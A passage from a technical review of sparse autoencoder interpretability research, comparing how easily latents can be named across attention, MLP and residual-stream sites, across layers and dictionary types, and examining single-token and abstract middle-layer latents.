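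Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the sites with a Friedman test, which ranks the sites within matched sets of ratings and checks whether any site tends to rank higher. They found no significant difference in the labels (p = .92). A moderate difference could still exist, because with 114 latents per site and about half of them nameable, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between two sites.

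The sites did differ in how much they gained from the newer dictionary (p = .047). Ratings run from 0 to 2, and the average gain from using a Gated SAE was:

| Site | Gain in average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention output | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

This matters for the comparison of sites, because the test that found no difference combined both kinds of dictionary. Suppose that the three sites have exactly the same average rating $m$ when both kinds count equally. If $\Delta_s$ is the gain at site $s$, the averages for each kind are

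$$\bar{r}_s^{\text{ReLU}} = m - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_s, \qquad \bar{r}_s^{\text{Gated}} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_s$$

With ReLU SAEs, the MLP output would then be the worst site, at $m - 0.20$, and the residual stream the best, at about $m + 0.04$. With Gated SAEs the order would reverse, with the MLP output at $m + 0.20$ and the residual stream at about $m - 0.04$. The intervals are wide, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But a researcher who tested only one kind of dictionary could have reported a difference between sites that would reverse with the other kind.

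The study also tested for differences between layers, separately in each model because the models' layers do not correspond. In Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found neither a steady trend with depth (p = .50) nor any other difference between layers (p = .57). In Gemma-7B, some layers had more interpretable latents than others (p = .003), but there was no significant steady trend with depth (p = .37). The difference between layers would remain significant after correcting for all eight layer tests in the study, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of running many tests. With only four layers, the data cannot show much more about how interpretability varies with depth.

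In Gemma-7B, some raters gave higher labels than others (p = .03). Every rater judged latents from every dictionary, which keeps a lenient rater from favouring one site, but the differences between raters still add noise to a small sample.

### Automated scores at all three sites

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gemma 2 9B with many more latents. They trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on all three sites after layers 9, 20 and 31. For the human ratings, they chose three dictionaries for each combination of site, layer and kind of SAE, with L0s closest to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from each of these 81 dictionaries, for a total of 405 ratings. They gave similar ratings to all three kinds of SAE. The paper does not break the human ratings down by site or layer, so we cannot tell from them whether either matters.

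For the automated scores, Google's model Gemini Flash described 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries and then predicted their activations. Layer 20 and the attention output (before the output map $W_O$) seemed to perform worst by this measure. Layer 20 is close to the middle of the 42-layer model under study, which suggests a dip in the middle rather than a steady decline.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues show these results only as charts of the score distributions and do not state in the text how large the differences are. Each combination of site and layer has about 17,000 latents, so sampling error is small and even a slight difference would be visible. Latents within any group vary a lot, and the researchers warn that average scores do not show this.

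The charts also combine dictionaries with very different L0. Latents tend to be easier to name when fewer are active at once, so if the attention dictionaries had a higher L0 on average, they could score lower for that reason alone. A higher L0 could also explain the low score at layer 20. Paulo and colleagues, who found a flat curve on the same model, used a single dictionary per layer, with an L0 of 34 at layer 20. They also scored latents with fuzzing and detection instead of simulation. Either difference could explain why they did not see the dip.

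Gulko and colleagues judged scores to be similar across sites when they applied CE-Bench, an automated benchmark, to Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 latents for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They based this on plots that followed much the same pattern at each site. CE-Bench depends only on the most responsive latents, so the typical attention latent could still be harder to name than the typical MLP latent.

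### Sites differ in how many latents are alive

The nameable share leaves out dead latents, so equal shares at two sites can cover very different fractions of their dictionaries. In their Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the percentage of live latents for each dictionary they trained. The table gives the range for their Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers. The attention and MLP dictionaries have 131,072 latents each, and the residual-stream dictionaries have 32,768.

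| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91–96% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| 12 | 64–74% | 95–98% | 73–86% |
| 16 | 79–85% | 97–99% | 63–83% |
| 20 | 83–89% | 98–99% | 59–68% |
| 28 | 68–72% | 98–99% | 30–41% |

Nearly all MLP latents are alive at every depth, but the share of residual stream latents that are alive falls to between 30% and 41% at layer 28. If 80% of the live latents at each site in this layer were nameable, nameable latents would make up about 78% of all MLP output latents, including dead ones, but only 24% to 33% of all residual stream latents.

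Dictionary size contributes to this. At layer 16, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained residual-stream dictionaries with 131,072 latents, of which only 30% to 39% were alive. These larger dictionaries still had more live latents in total, but most of the added latents were dead.

Some early MLP dictionaries also had dead latents, clearly because of how they were trained. At layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, the older ReLU SAEs had 196,608 latents each. As the sparsity penalty weakened, L0 rose from 20 to 43 to 65, and the share of live latents fell from 96% to 75% to 43%, which left about 112,000 dead in the last dictionary. Gated SAEs for the same MLP, over a similar range of L0, kept at least 98% of their latents alive. The ReLU SAEs also kept over 99% alive at layers 12 and 16, so the problem was specific to certain combinations of layer and settings.

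Newer methods have mostly solved the problem of dead latents. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report few dead latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, while SAEs trained with the original Gated method had about 40% dead latents at layer 20. The percentages of live latents in the Pythia dictionaries are therefore a poor guide to current dictionaries. They still matter for interpreting the early studies, because the latents that stayed live may not have been typical of what the site contains.

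### Attention latents and depth

For attention output, there is a direct measurement of the nameable share at every layer of a model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary for each of the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 Small. They drew 30 live latents at random from each layer and judged by hand whether each was interpretable. Across all layers, 80% were. Grouping the layers in fours makes the trend easier to see:

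| Layers | Share in each layer | Share in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 97%, 87%, 97%, 77% | 89% |
| 4–7 | 97%, 80%, 77%, 70% | 81% |
| 8–11 | 60%, 77%, 80%, 63% | 70% |

The share for a single layer is based on 30 latents and has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, so the rise from 60% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 10 may be chance. Sampling error does not easily explain the fall from 89% to 70%, because each group has 120 latents. Differences in L0 do not explain the fall either, since layer 11 has the second lowest L0 in the model (8) but also the second lowest share.

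Kissane and colleagues rated only one layer in each of the other models, so those results add little about depth. They judged 66% of latents interpretable at layer 6 of Gemma-2B and 83% in the second layer of a two-layer model. The Gemma-2B dictionary had an L0 of 90, far above the 3 to 21 of the GPT-2 dictionaries, so it is hard to attribute its lower share to the model or the layer.

People need different evidence to interpret attention latents than latents at other sites, because attention moves information from earlier tokens. One latent in the two-layer model fires on a token that came just before "board" earlier in the text. If the text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the latent fires on the second "black", and the model becomes more likely to predict "board". Continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in this way is called induction. Someone who looks only at the tokens on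 which the latent fires will see many unrelated words. The pattern becomes obvious once they see which earlier tokens contributed to the activation.

Kissane and colleagues could show this because they trained their dictionaries on the outputs of the heads before $W_O$. Let $z_h$ be the output of head $h$, and let $w_{i,h}$ be the part of latent $i$'s encoder direction that reads from this head. Leaving out constant terms, the latent's activation before the ReLU is a sum over heads:

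$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_h w_{i,h}^\top z_h$$

Each $z_h$ is in turn a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the activation can be divided exactly among the tokens it came from. The people judging the latents saw this breakdown, along with example texts and the output tokens that each latent promotes. They had more information than the scorer in most automated tests, which may have raised the share of latents they could name.

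Kissane and colleagues expected that training after $W_O$ would give the same latents, because $W_O$ is linear. This is plausible, but linearity alone does not guarantee it, since a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. A dictionary trained to minimise squared error will give more weight to the stretched directions, so the share of latents that people can name may differ somewhat before and after $W_O$.

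He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, also found that attention latents become harder to describe with depth. Their method, Lorsa, is a sparse replacement for an attention layer. In Pythia-160M, it replaces a layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active on each token. Each small head writes to the residual stream in a single direction, so researchers can describe it as they would a latent.

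He et al. compared Lorsa heads with attention SAEs of the same size, using 100 heads or latents for each score distribution. They ran 24 comparisons across the 12 layers. Some used the text on which a unit is most active, and others used the pattern of earlier tokens that contributed to its activation. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. At the 5% level, about one of 24 comparisons should be significant by chance, so some of the nine differences are probably real, but neither method is clearly better.

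Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers, for which He and colleagues suggest two possible explanations:

- **The latents have more meanings.** Units in later layers may be more polysemantic, so that no single description fits.
- **The scoring misses distant context.** Automated scoring may be bad at recognising patterns that depend on text far back.

The true nameable share would fall only if more latents were polysemantic. The GPT-2 results give some support for this, because people who could see the contributing tokens also found fewer interpretable latents in later layers. This evidence is fairly weak, since the two studies used different models and people can miss distant patterns too.

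The fall with depth seems to conflict with the Gated SAE study, in which raters found no steady trend across layers. But the tests for a trend combined all three sites, and the raters judged only 10 attention latents per layer in Pythia-2.8B and 16 in Gemma-7B, so the tests could easily have missed a fall in the attention output alone.

Attention output may also be harder for dictionaries to represent. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained SAEs on all three sites at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. When they replaced activations in the 1.7B model with the dictionary's reconstruction, text prediction generally worsened more for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream. At layer 2, the larger of their two attention dictionaries also reconstructed activations unusually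 badly. They suggest that this dictionary may have split stable latents into narrower and less consistent ones.

This result is about reconstruction, not whether people can name the latents. A dictionary could miss much of an activation even if all of its latents had clear meanings. Poor reconstruction is still a reason for caution with attention latents, because the nameable share doesn't count whatever the dictionary misses.

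### The same MLP with a different dictionary

The clearest evidence that a low score need not be the site's fault comes from transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLPs, with the same text and the same number of latents. They also tried a version called a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

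$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

They scored about 500 latents for each kind of dictionary. The table shows the fuzzing scores in percent, where $K$ is the number of latents active on each token.

| Model | $K$ | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 |
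| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 |

In Pythia-160M with $K = 32$, the transcoder scores 10.8 points higher than the SAE on fuzzing. It also scores higher on detection (78.7 versus 70.2) and simulation (0.46 versus 0.28), so the advantage does not depend on one test. Adding a skip connection raises the fuzzing score by only one more point, so most of the gain comes from predicting the output instead of rebuilding it.

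Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose attribute the gain to the task each dictionary learns. An SAE learns to compress a vector, so its latents can be any pieces that help rebuild that vector. A transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does, so its latents should correspond more closely to the concepts the MLP needs to process its input. Such a latent fires because of something in the MLP's input, which may make it easier to link to the text. They also think the skip connection helps because it handles the linear part of the computation, leaving the rest to the latents. The scores fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

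Poor SAE training could explain part of the gap between SAE and skip transcoder scores in Gemma 2 2B, where the SAEs account for only 17% to 22% of the variance in the layers tested and the skip transcoders for 67% to 82%. It does not explain the gap in Pythia-160M. At layer 6, the plain transcoder's latents score better than the SAE's, even though the transcoder accounts for slightly less of the variance in the MLP output (78%, against 81% for the SAE).

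The transcoder scores also vary less from latent to latent, and their descriptions stay more accurate on text that activates the latent only weakly. The table reports average scores rather than shares, but a higher average with a narrower spread almost certainly means a larger share of latents above a moderate cutoff.

Changing the dictionary on the same MLP moved the average fuzzing score by 4 to 15 points, whereas the residual stream and MLP output of Llama 3.1 8B differed by 2 points in the median. If transcoders brought the same gain in that model as in Llama 3.2 1B, the MLP would score well above the residual stream instead of slightly below it. The SAE scores alone therefore don't show that MLPs compute things that are harder to name.

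However, predicting a block's output does not always produce latents that are easier to name, so the transcoder result may not carry over to other sites. Lorsa learns to predict an attention layer's output from its input, roughly as a transcoder does for an MLP, but it scored about the same as attention SAEs. Attention may differ from MLPs because both Lorsa and attention SAEs have the same difficulty with distant context, or because Lorsa is a less mature method.

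Even smaller changes to a dictionary can outweigh the differences between sites. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard SAEs with SAEs that separately handle the few activations that are far larger than all the others. It tests both at one middle layer in each of eight models. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, the change raised the average score from 0.551 to 0.732, where guessing gives 0.5. The same change lowered scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

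The scores also depended on which language model wrote the descriptions and which scored them. The standard dictionary scored 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model scored them, but 0.669 when the two models swapped roles. The site and layer were the same in both cases. Scores for different sites are therefore comparable only if they come from the same describing model and the same scoring model.

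Equal shares of nameable latents at two sites can correspond to very different amounts of named computation across a whole model, because latents may repeat between layers. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose cite earlier research which found that SAEs on neighbouring residual-stream layers learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. If 80% of latents are nameable at each of two neighbouring layers, the two MLP dictionaries together contain about twice as many distinct nameable latents as one of them, while the two residual-stream dictionaries may contain only slightly more than one.

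A fair comparison of sites would use dictionaries of the same kind, size and L0, and score them with the same models. Alibaba's Qwen3 dictionaries nearly meet the first condition. They cover all three sites at every layer of two models, in matching sizes and with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The evaluation published with them covers reconstruction and steering but has no naming scores. Llama Scope, an earlier set of dictionaries for each layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, would allow a similar test on a larger model.

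## What do early-layer latents respond to, and are they easy to name?

The earliest layers in Gemma 2 9B score low, which is surprising because early latents should mostly respond to particular words or pieces of words, and words are easy to name. Latents that respond to a single word are most concentrated in early layers, but in the main published count they make up at most a little over 1% of a layer, so they are little help in predicting how the typical early latent will score.

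### Why early latents should follow tokens

A language model first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. Before the first layer runs, the residual stream at each position holds only this embedding and, in some models, a code for the position. It holds nothing about the neighbouring words, because only attention moves information between positions. The latents of a dictionary trained on these activations can therefore respond only to tokens, groups of tokens and positions.

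When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the model has to join them before it can treat them as a word, a process called detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied it by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally receives whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the whole word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

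They then copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one, and measured how much of the gap in similarity this closed:

- **Same second piece ("po|or" and "err|or"):** Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap.
- **Same first piece ("fo|lder" and "fo|od"):** Copying that attention output closed only 1%, but copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%.

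Attention in layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0) brings in information about the earlier piece of a word, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. Across twelve models, joining the pieces took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode position by rotating attention vectors (RoPE) and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a vector for each position. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also reports that MLP layers supply a word's representation before that representation appears at the word's last token.

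Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how closely latents follow tokens at each depth of several Pythia models. If $p_t$ is the fraction of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the spread over tokens is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

$H$ is zero for a latent that fires on one token only. In trained models it rises with depth, as the argument predicts. (In networks with random weights it stays low, although the latents often score about as well.)

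Early layers also respond to more than individual tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text after only one round of attention.

### Shallow patterns in early neurons

The claim that early layers respond to surface patterns is older than dictionary latents. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 10 MLP neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 pieces of text that activated it most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students called a pattern shallow if it was a recurring word or phrase, and semantic if it was a recurring topic.

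Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 fired on text about television shows. To check this, Geva and colleagues took 1,600 neurons and, for each neuron, removed one token from each of the 50 texts that activated it most. Removing the last token changed the activations less in upper layers, which suggests that neurons there depend less on the exact word.

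This is good evidence about what early neurons respond to, but it doesn't show that they are easy to name. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, but they found an average of 3.6 per neuron, and each pattern needed to cover only three out of 25 texts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is polysemantic, even if each pattern is simple.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained models with a new activation function designed to give more neurons a single meaning. Many early-layer neurons in these models fired on words made of several tokens, such as the "ing" that completes "Trending". Others fired on a token in one context only. Separate neurons responded to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and none of the three responded to the English word.

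Elhage and colleagues called these observations very preliminary, and they later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, the method they had used. They also reported almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models despite significant effort, so those neurons were not easy to name even though their content was simple.

### Counting single-token latents

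Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, made the most direct count of token-level latents. They searched 3.9 million residual-stream latents in six models for those that fire on one vocabulary item and its close variants. Their main test, which can be called the activation test, uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most and has three criteria:

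1. **Gap:** The strongest activation $v_1$ must exceed the next strongest, $v_2$, by a wide margin: $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1 \ge 0.3$.
2. **Purity:** Forms of one word must fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
3. **Complete word:** The token must start with a word boundary, which excludes fragments from the middle of a word.

Suppose a latent's strongest activation is 10, on "triangle", and the next is 6. The gap is $(10-6)/10 = 0.4$. If forms of "triangle" fill 15 of the 20 places, the purity is 0.75, and the latent passes. If the second activation were 8, the gap would be 0.2 and the latent would fail, even if forms of "triangle" filled all 20 places. So the test can reject latents that would be very easy to name.

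In GPT-2 Small, the count depends heavily on the criteria. The table counts latents in all 12 layers together.

| Gap | Purity | Complete word required | Latents found | Description contains the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 81% |

Cho and colleagues used the third row. Of those 364 latents, 331 (91%) are in layer 0 and 17 are in layer 1. But each layer has 24,576 latents, so the 331 make up only 1.35% of layer 0, and the rest of that layer's latents fail the test.

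Most latents that closely follow one token fail the complete-word criterion. Dropping this criterion raises the count from 364 to 4,227, so latents for word fragments and other tokens without a word boundary outnumber those for complete words by more than ten to one.

The descriptions on Neuronpedia contain the top token for 64% of the single-token latents, compared with 8% of the others. This supports the idea that single-token latents are easy to name, but it doesn't measure the share of latents that people can name. A description can contain the right word and still predict activations badly, and when a latent responds to many words, there is little reason for its description to include the top one.

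Single-token latents, again measured as a share of one layer's width, fall to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Cho and colleagues present this as a decline with model size but warn that three models cannot establish a trend. Vocabulary size is another possible cause. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, or two for each latent in a layer's dictionary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and these dictionaries have 16,384 latents per layer, or about 16 tokens for each latent, so a much smaller share of its tokens could have their own latent.

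Two other results fit this explanation. The share of single-token latents in GPT-2 dictionaries rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the dictionary grew eightfold. In layer 0 of GPT-2, two thirds of single-token latents stand for words of middling frequency, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 27% of the other latents. Rarer words more often share a latent with other words.

### The change between layers 0 and 1

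GPT-2's dictionaries change abruptly between layers 0 and 1. Cho and colleagues looked for latents in neighbouring layers that point in similar directions. About 87% of layer 0 latents had no close match in layer 1, while only 16% of layer 1 latents had no close match in layer 2. They also compared the 50 main directions of each dictionary with those of the next layer's dictionary, using a score that equals 1 when the two sets span the same space. The score was 0.26 for layers 0 and 1, and above 0.9 for later pairs.

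Much of this comes from where the dictionary takes its activations. According to Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb*, the public record for the layer-0 dictionary, its input is the residual stream before layer 0 runs. The dictionary therefore describes embeddings, before attention has added anything to them. The layer-1 dictionary comes after a full round of attention and MLP computation. The 91% figure means that single-token latents are common in the embeddings and rare once the first layer has run.

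Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries take activations after each layer, so "layer 0" in Gemma corresponds to "layer 1" in GPT-2, where only 0.07% of latents pass the activation test. Comparing layer 0 between the two models is therefore misleading.

Gemma 2 2B also has an early break, with 83% of layer-0 latents having no match in layer 1. Because of the numbering, this break falls across layer 1, the same layer where Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B starts to join split words. The change is more gradual than in GPT-2, since 52% of layer-1 latents still have no match in layer 2.

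The distribution of single-token latents over Gemma's layers is less clear, because Cho and colleagues counted them there with a different method. Their direction test compares each latent's direction with the embeddings of all tokens, without using activations. It selects a latent if its cosine similarity to the closest token is above 0.2 and exceeds its similarity to the second-closest token by a margin in the top 1% for that layer. The test therefore cannot select more than 1% of a layer's latents, or about 164 in these dictionaries.

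In Gemma 2 2B, the direction test selects 82 latents in layer 0, 157 in layer 2 and 51 in layer 19. Layer 2 is almost at the ceiling, so its true number could be much higher. The two tests can also give very different counts. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.01% for layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B, or one or two latents, but the direction test selects 76.

### What happens when a single-token latent is removed

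A latent could be easy to name without affecting the model's predictions, so Cho and colleagues removed single-token latents from the residual stream one at a time. To remove latent $i$, they replaced the activation vector $a$ with $a - f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $w_i$ is its direction. They then measured the change in the model's score (logit) for the latent's own token. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one dictionary, the score fell significantly more than it did for comparable latents of other kinds.

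In Gemma 2 2B, removing latents damages the output more in deeper layers. With Gemma Scope, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early latents had about seven times as large a total effect on the layers that follow. This may be partly because early latents have more layers after them to affect.

The trend does not hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope dictionaries, the average change was largest at layer 1 (−1.83) and shrank to −0.11 by layer 30. Removing an early token latent can therefore have a large or tiny direct effect on the output, depending on the model and dictionary.

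### The 46-fold gap between SAE families

The activation test finds single-token latents 46 times as often in Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope as in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Taken at face value, this would mean that Gemma Scope produces many latents of the kind easiest to name and Llama Scope produces almost none.

Most of the gap seems to come from the test. Cho and colleagues explain that Llama Scope's dictionaries were converted from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the activation distribution the test relies on. The direction test finds 2,872 single-token latents in Llama Scope (0.27% of the total), 60% of them in layers 0 to 5, and 3,759 in Gemma 2 9B (0.55%). The gap shrinks from 46-fold to twofold, although the test's 1% ceiling may hide part of the difference.

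The families also differ in the effect of a removal. In Llama Scope, the token's rank among the model's predictions, read at the same layer, stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of latents, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that other latents in Llama Scope carry the same information.

Llama Scope was tested only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the models could be responsible for any difference between Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope on Gemma 3 1B also reached 91%, close to the Llama Scope figures.

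Even within the same model, the depth at which token latents are most common depends partly on the dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, the direction test selects 82 latents in layer 0 and 156 in layer 1 with Gemma Scope. With a set of BatchTopK dictionaries, which limit the number of active latents across a batch, it selects 260 in layer 0 and 64 in layer 1.

### Why do Gemma 2 9B's earliest layers score lowest?

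Paulo and colleagues found low scores for early-layer latents in Gemma 2 9B, even though single-token latents are easy to name. The simplest explanation is that single-token latents are too rare to affect the median much. If they made up 1% of a layer's latents and all had perfect scores, the median would hardly change.

A rough count suggests that most of those latents respond to groups of tokens. The layer-0 dictionary that Paulo and colleagues used has 131,072 latents, of which 30 are active on an average token. If each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary activated 30 latents regardless of context, the average latent would respond to

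$$\frac{256{,}000 \times 30}{131{,}072} \approx 59 \text{ tokens}$$

This is only an estimate, because rare tokens may activate fewer latents and context already has some influence after one layer. Still, a dictionary of this size and sparsity is very unlikely to consist mainly of single-token latents.

The three layer-0 descriptions that Paulo and colleagues give for their sample sentence all concern groups of words. Two of the groups are loose. One covers sports, social groups and objects, and the other, "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scores 0.68 and 0.56. The caption lists detection first, but 0.56 is probably the detection score, because almost any 32-token snippet contains a noun that fits. The third description, for adjectives of expertise, scores above 0.8 on both tests, so a group of words can be easy to name if its members have something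 in common.

By layer 5, descriptions for the same sentence are more specific. One latent responds to feminine pronouns and nouns (0.95 and 0.88), and another to a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation (0.90 and 0.82). These examples fit the rise in scores after the first few layers. However, the examples come from latents that were highly active on four chosen words, which probably favours broad latents over rare and specific ones.

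The instructions could also have caused the vague descriptions. Paulo and colleagues told the describing model to summarise the pattern rather than focus on giving examples of important tokens. A summary suits a latent with an abstract meaning, but the best description of a latent that fires on a few dozen loosely related words may be a list of them. The expertise description is the only one of the three that quotes words, and it has the highest scores.

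On Neuronpedia, a describer's label can be too general even for a latent that responds to a single token. Cho and colleagues matched two latents for the LaTeX command "operatorname" in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One is labeled "the string operatorname" and the other "mathematical operators and functions".

Nobody has tested whether different instructions would raise the scores for early-layer latents in particular. Paulo and colleagues tried a prompt that made the describer list the marked words before summarising them. The median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, but they don't break it down by layer, and the final description still had to be a summary.

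Splitting words into fragments may also lower the scores in the earliest layers. Gemma 2 uses RoPE, so by Busigin and Pinter's estimate it should combine fragments into words within its first few layers, roughly where the scores level off. Before that, a latent for "or" might fire in both "poor" and "error", which share no meaning for a describer to find. GPT-2's many word-fragment latents make this explanation plausible, but no study has compared scores for fragments and complete words in Gemma's early layers.

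Some early latents may depend on context that the describer isn't given. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token snippets to miss latents that respond to longer stretches of text, and GPT-2's first layer contains context-sensitive neurons, so such responses can arise early. This explanation is also untested, and it would account for the curve only if the missing context affected early layers more than later ones.

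Differences in sparsity probably don't explain this. Latents tend to be easier to name when fewer are active at once, and layer 0 is tied for the lowest L0 of all 42 layers, at 30, so sparsity alone should have given it some of the highest scores.

A direct test would rescore the same early latents using a plain list of each latent's top tokens instead of its description. If the lists predicted activations well on new text, the latents would be simple, and the describer's instructions would be the cause of the low scores. If the lists also predicted poorly, the latents would be more likely to depend on context or respond to a real mixture of meanings.

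## What do middle-layer latents respond to, and how well do their names hold?

Beyond the first few layers, a latent can be abstract, meaning that it responds to the same idea in different wordings, in different languages, or even in a picture. Researchers expect to find abstract latents mainly in the middle of a network, after the model has combined the words into a meaning and before it narrows down the next word. These latents often have short, memorable names, but it is hard to tell how far each name applies.

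### Abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from the AI company Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Three latents show what "abstract" means in practice:

- **Golden Gate Bridge:** This latent fires on mentions of the bridge in English. It was also the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Russian, Greek, Vietnamese and other languages. It fires on pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.
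- **Code error:** This one fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, the model produced an error message.
- **Unsafe code:** This latent fires on security holes in programs, and also on images of people bypassing security measures.

All three come from halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues give three reasons for their choice of site and layer. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also collects the output of all earlier layers, which should help with concepts that the model spreads over several of them. Finally, they expected the middle layer to contain interesting, abstract latents. Only this last reason concerns depth, and their results can't confirm it, because they did not publish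 the same search at an early or late layer. The most famous nameable latents are therefore not evidence for or against names being easier to find in the middle.

Templeton and colleagues also chose their first examples because they were easy to interpret, and warn that they are not representative. The same layer contains latents for single words. On the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", one of the most active latents responds to the word "alone" and another to "be" in phrases like "want to be". The two latents that did most to make the model answer "sad" were more abstract, one for needing to be alone and one for sadness.

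Latents that nobody picked for their interpretations can look more ordinary. The sample sentence that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B includes one latent from layer 15 and one from layer 20, out of 42 layers. The layer 15 description is about personal pronouns and scored 0.90 and 0.70 on the two tests. The layer 20 description covers "actions, services, or objects related to online platforms" and scored 0.71 and 0.75. Neither name is as specific as "Golden Gate Bridge", though two latents are too few to represent a layer.

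Latents shared by many languages also occur outside the middle layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) covers about two million latents from all layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Those shared by 9 to 15 languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers, while those specific to one language are mostly in the middle to late layers. A shared latent isn't necessarily abstract, since one for digits or punctuation could also work in many languages.

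### Does meaning carry over between languages?

Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests this at every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The study uses Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and prepared each in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers per language checked and corrected them.

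For each text, Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token in each layer, usually around 20. The overlap between two texts is the number of latents they share divided by the number active in either. If the texts activate $a$ and $b$ latents and have $m$ in common, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{m}{a + b - m}$$

| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
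| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | high until a sharp drop near the output |
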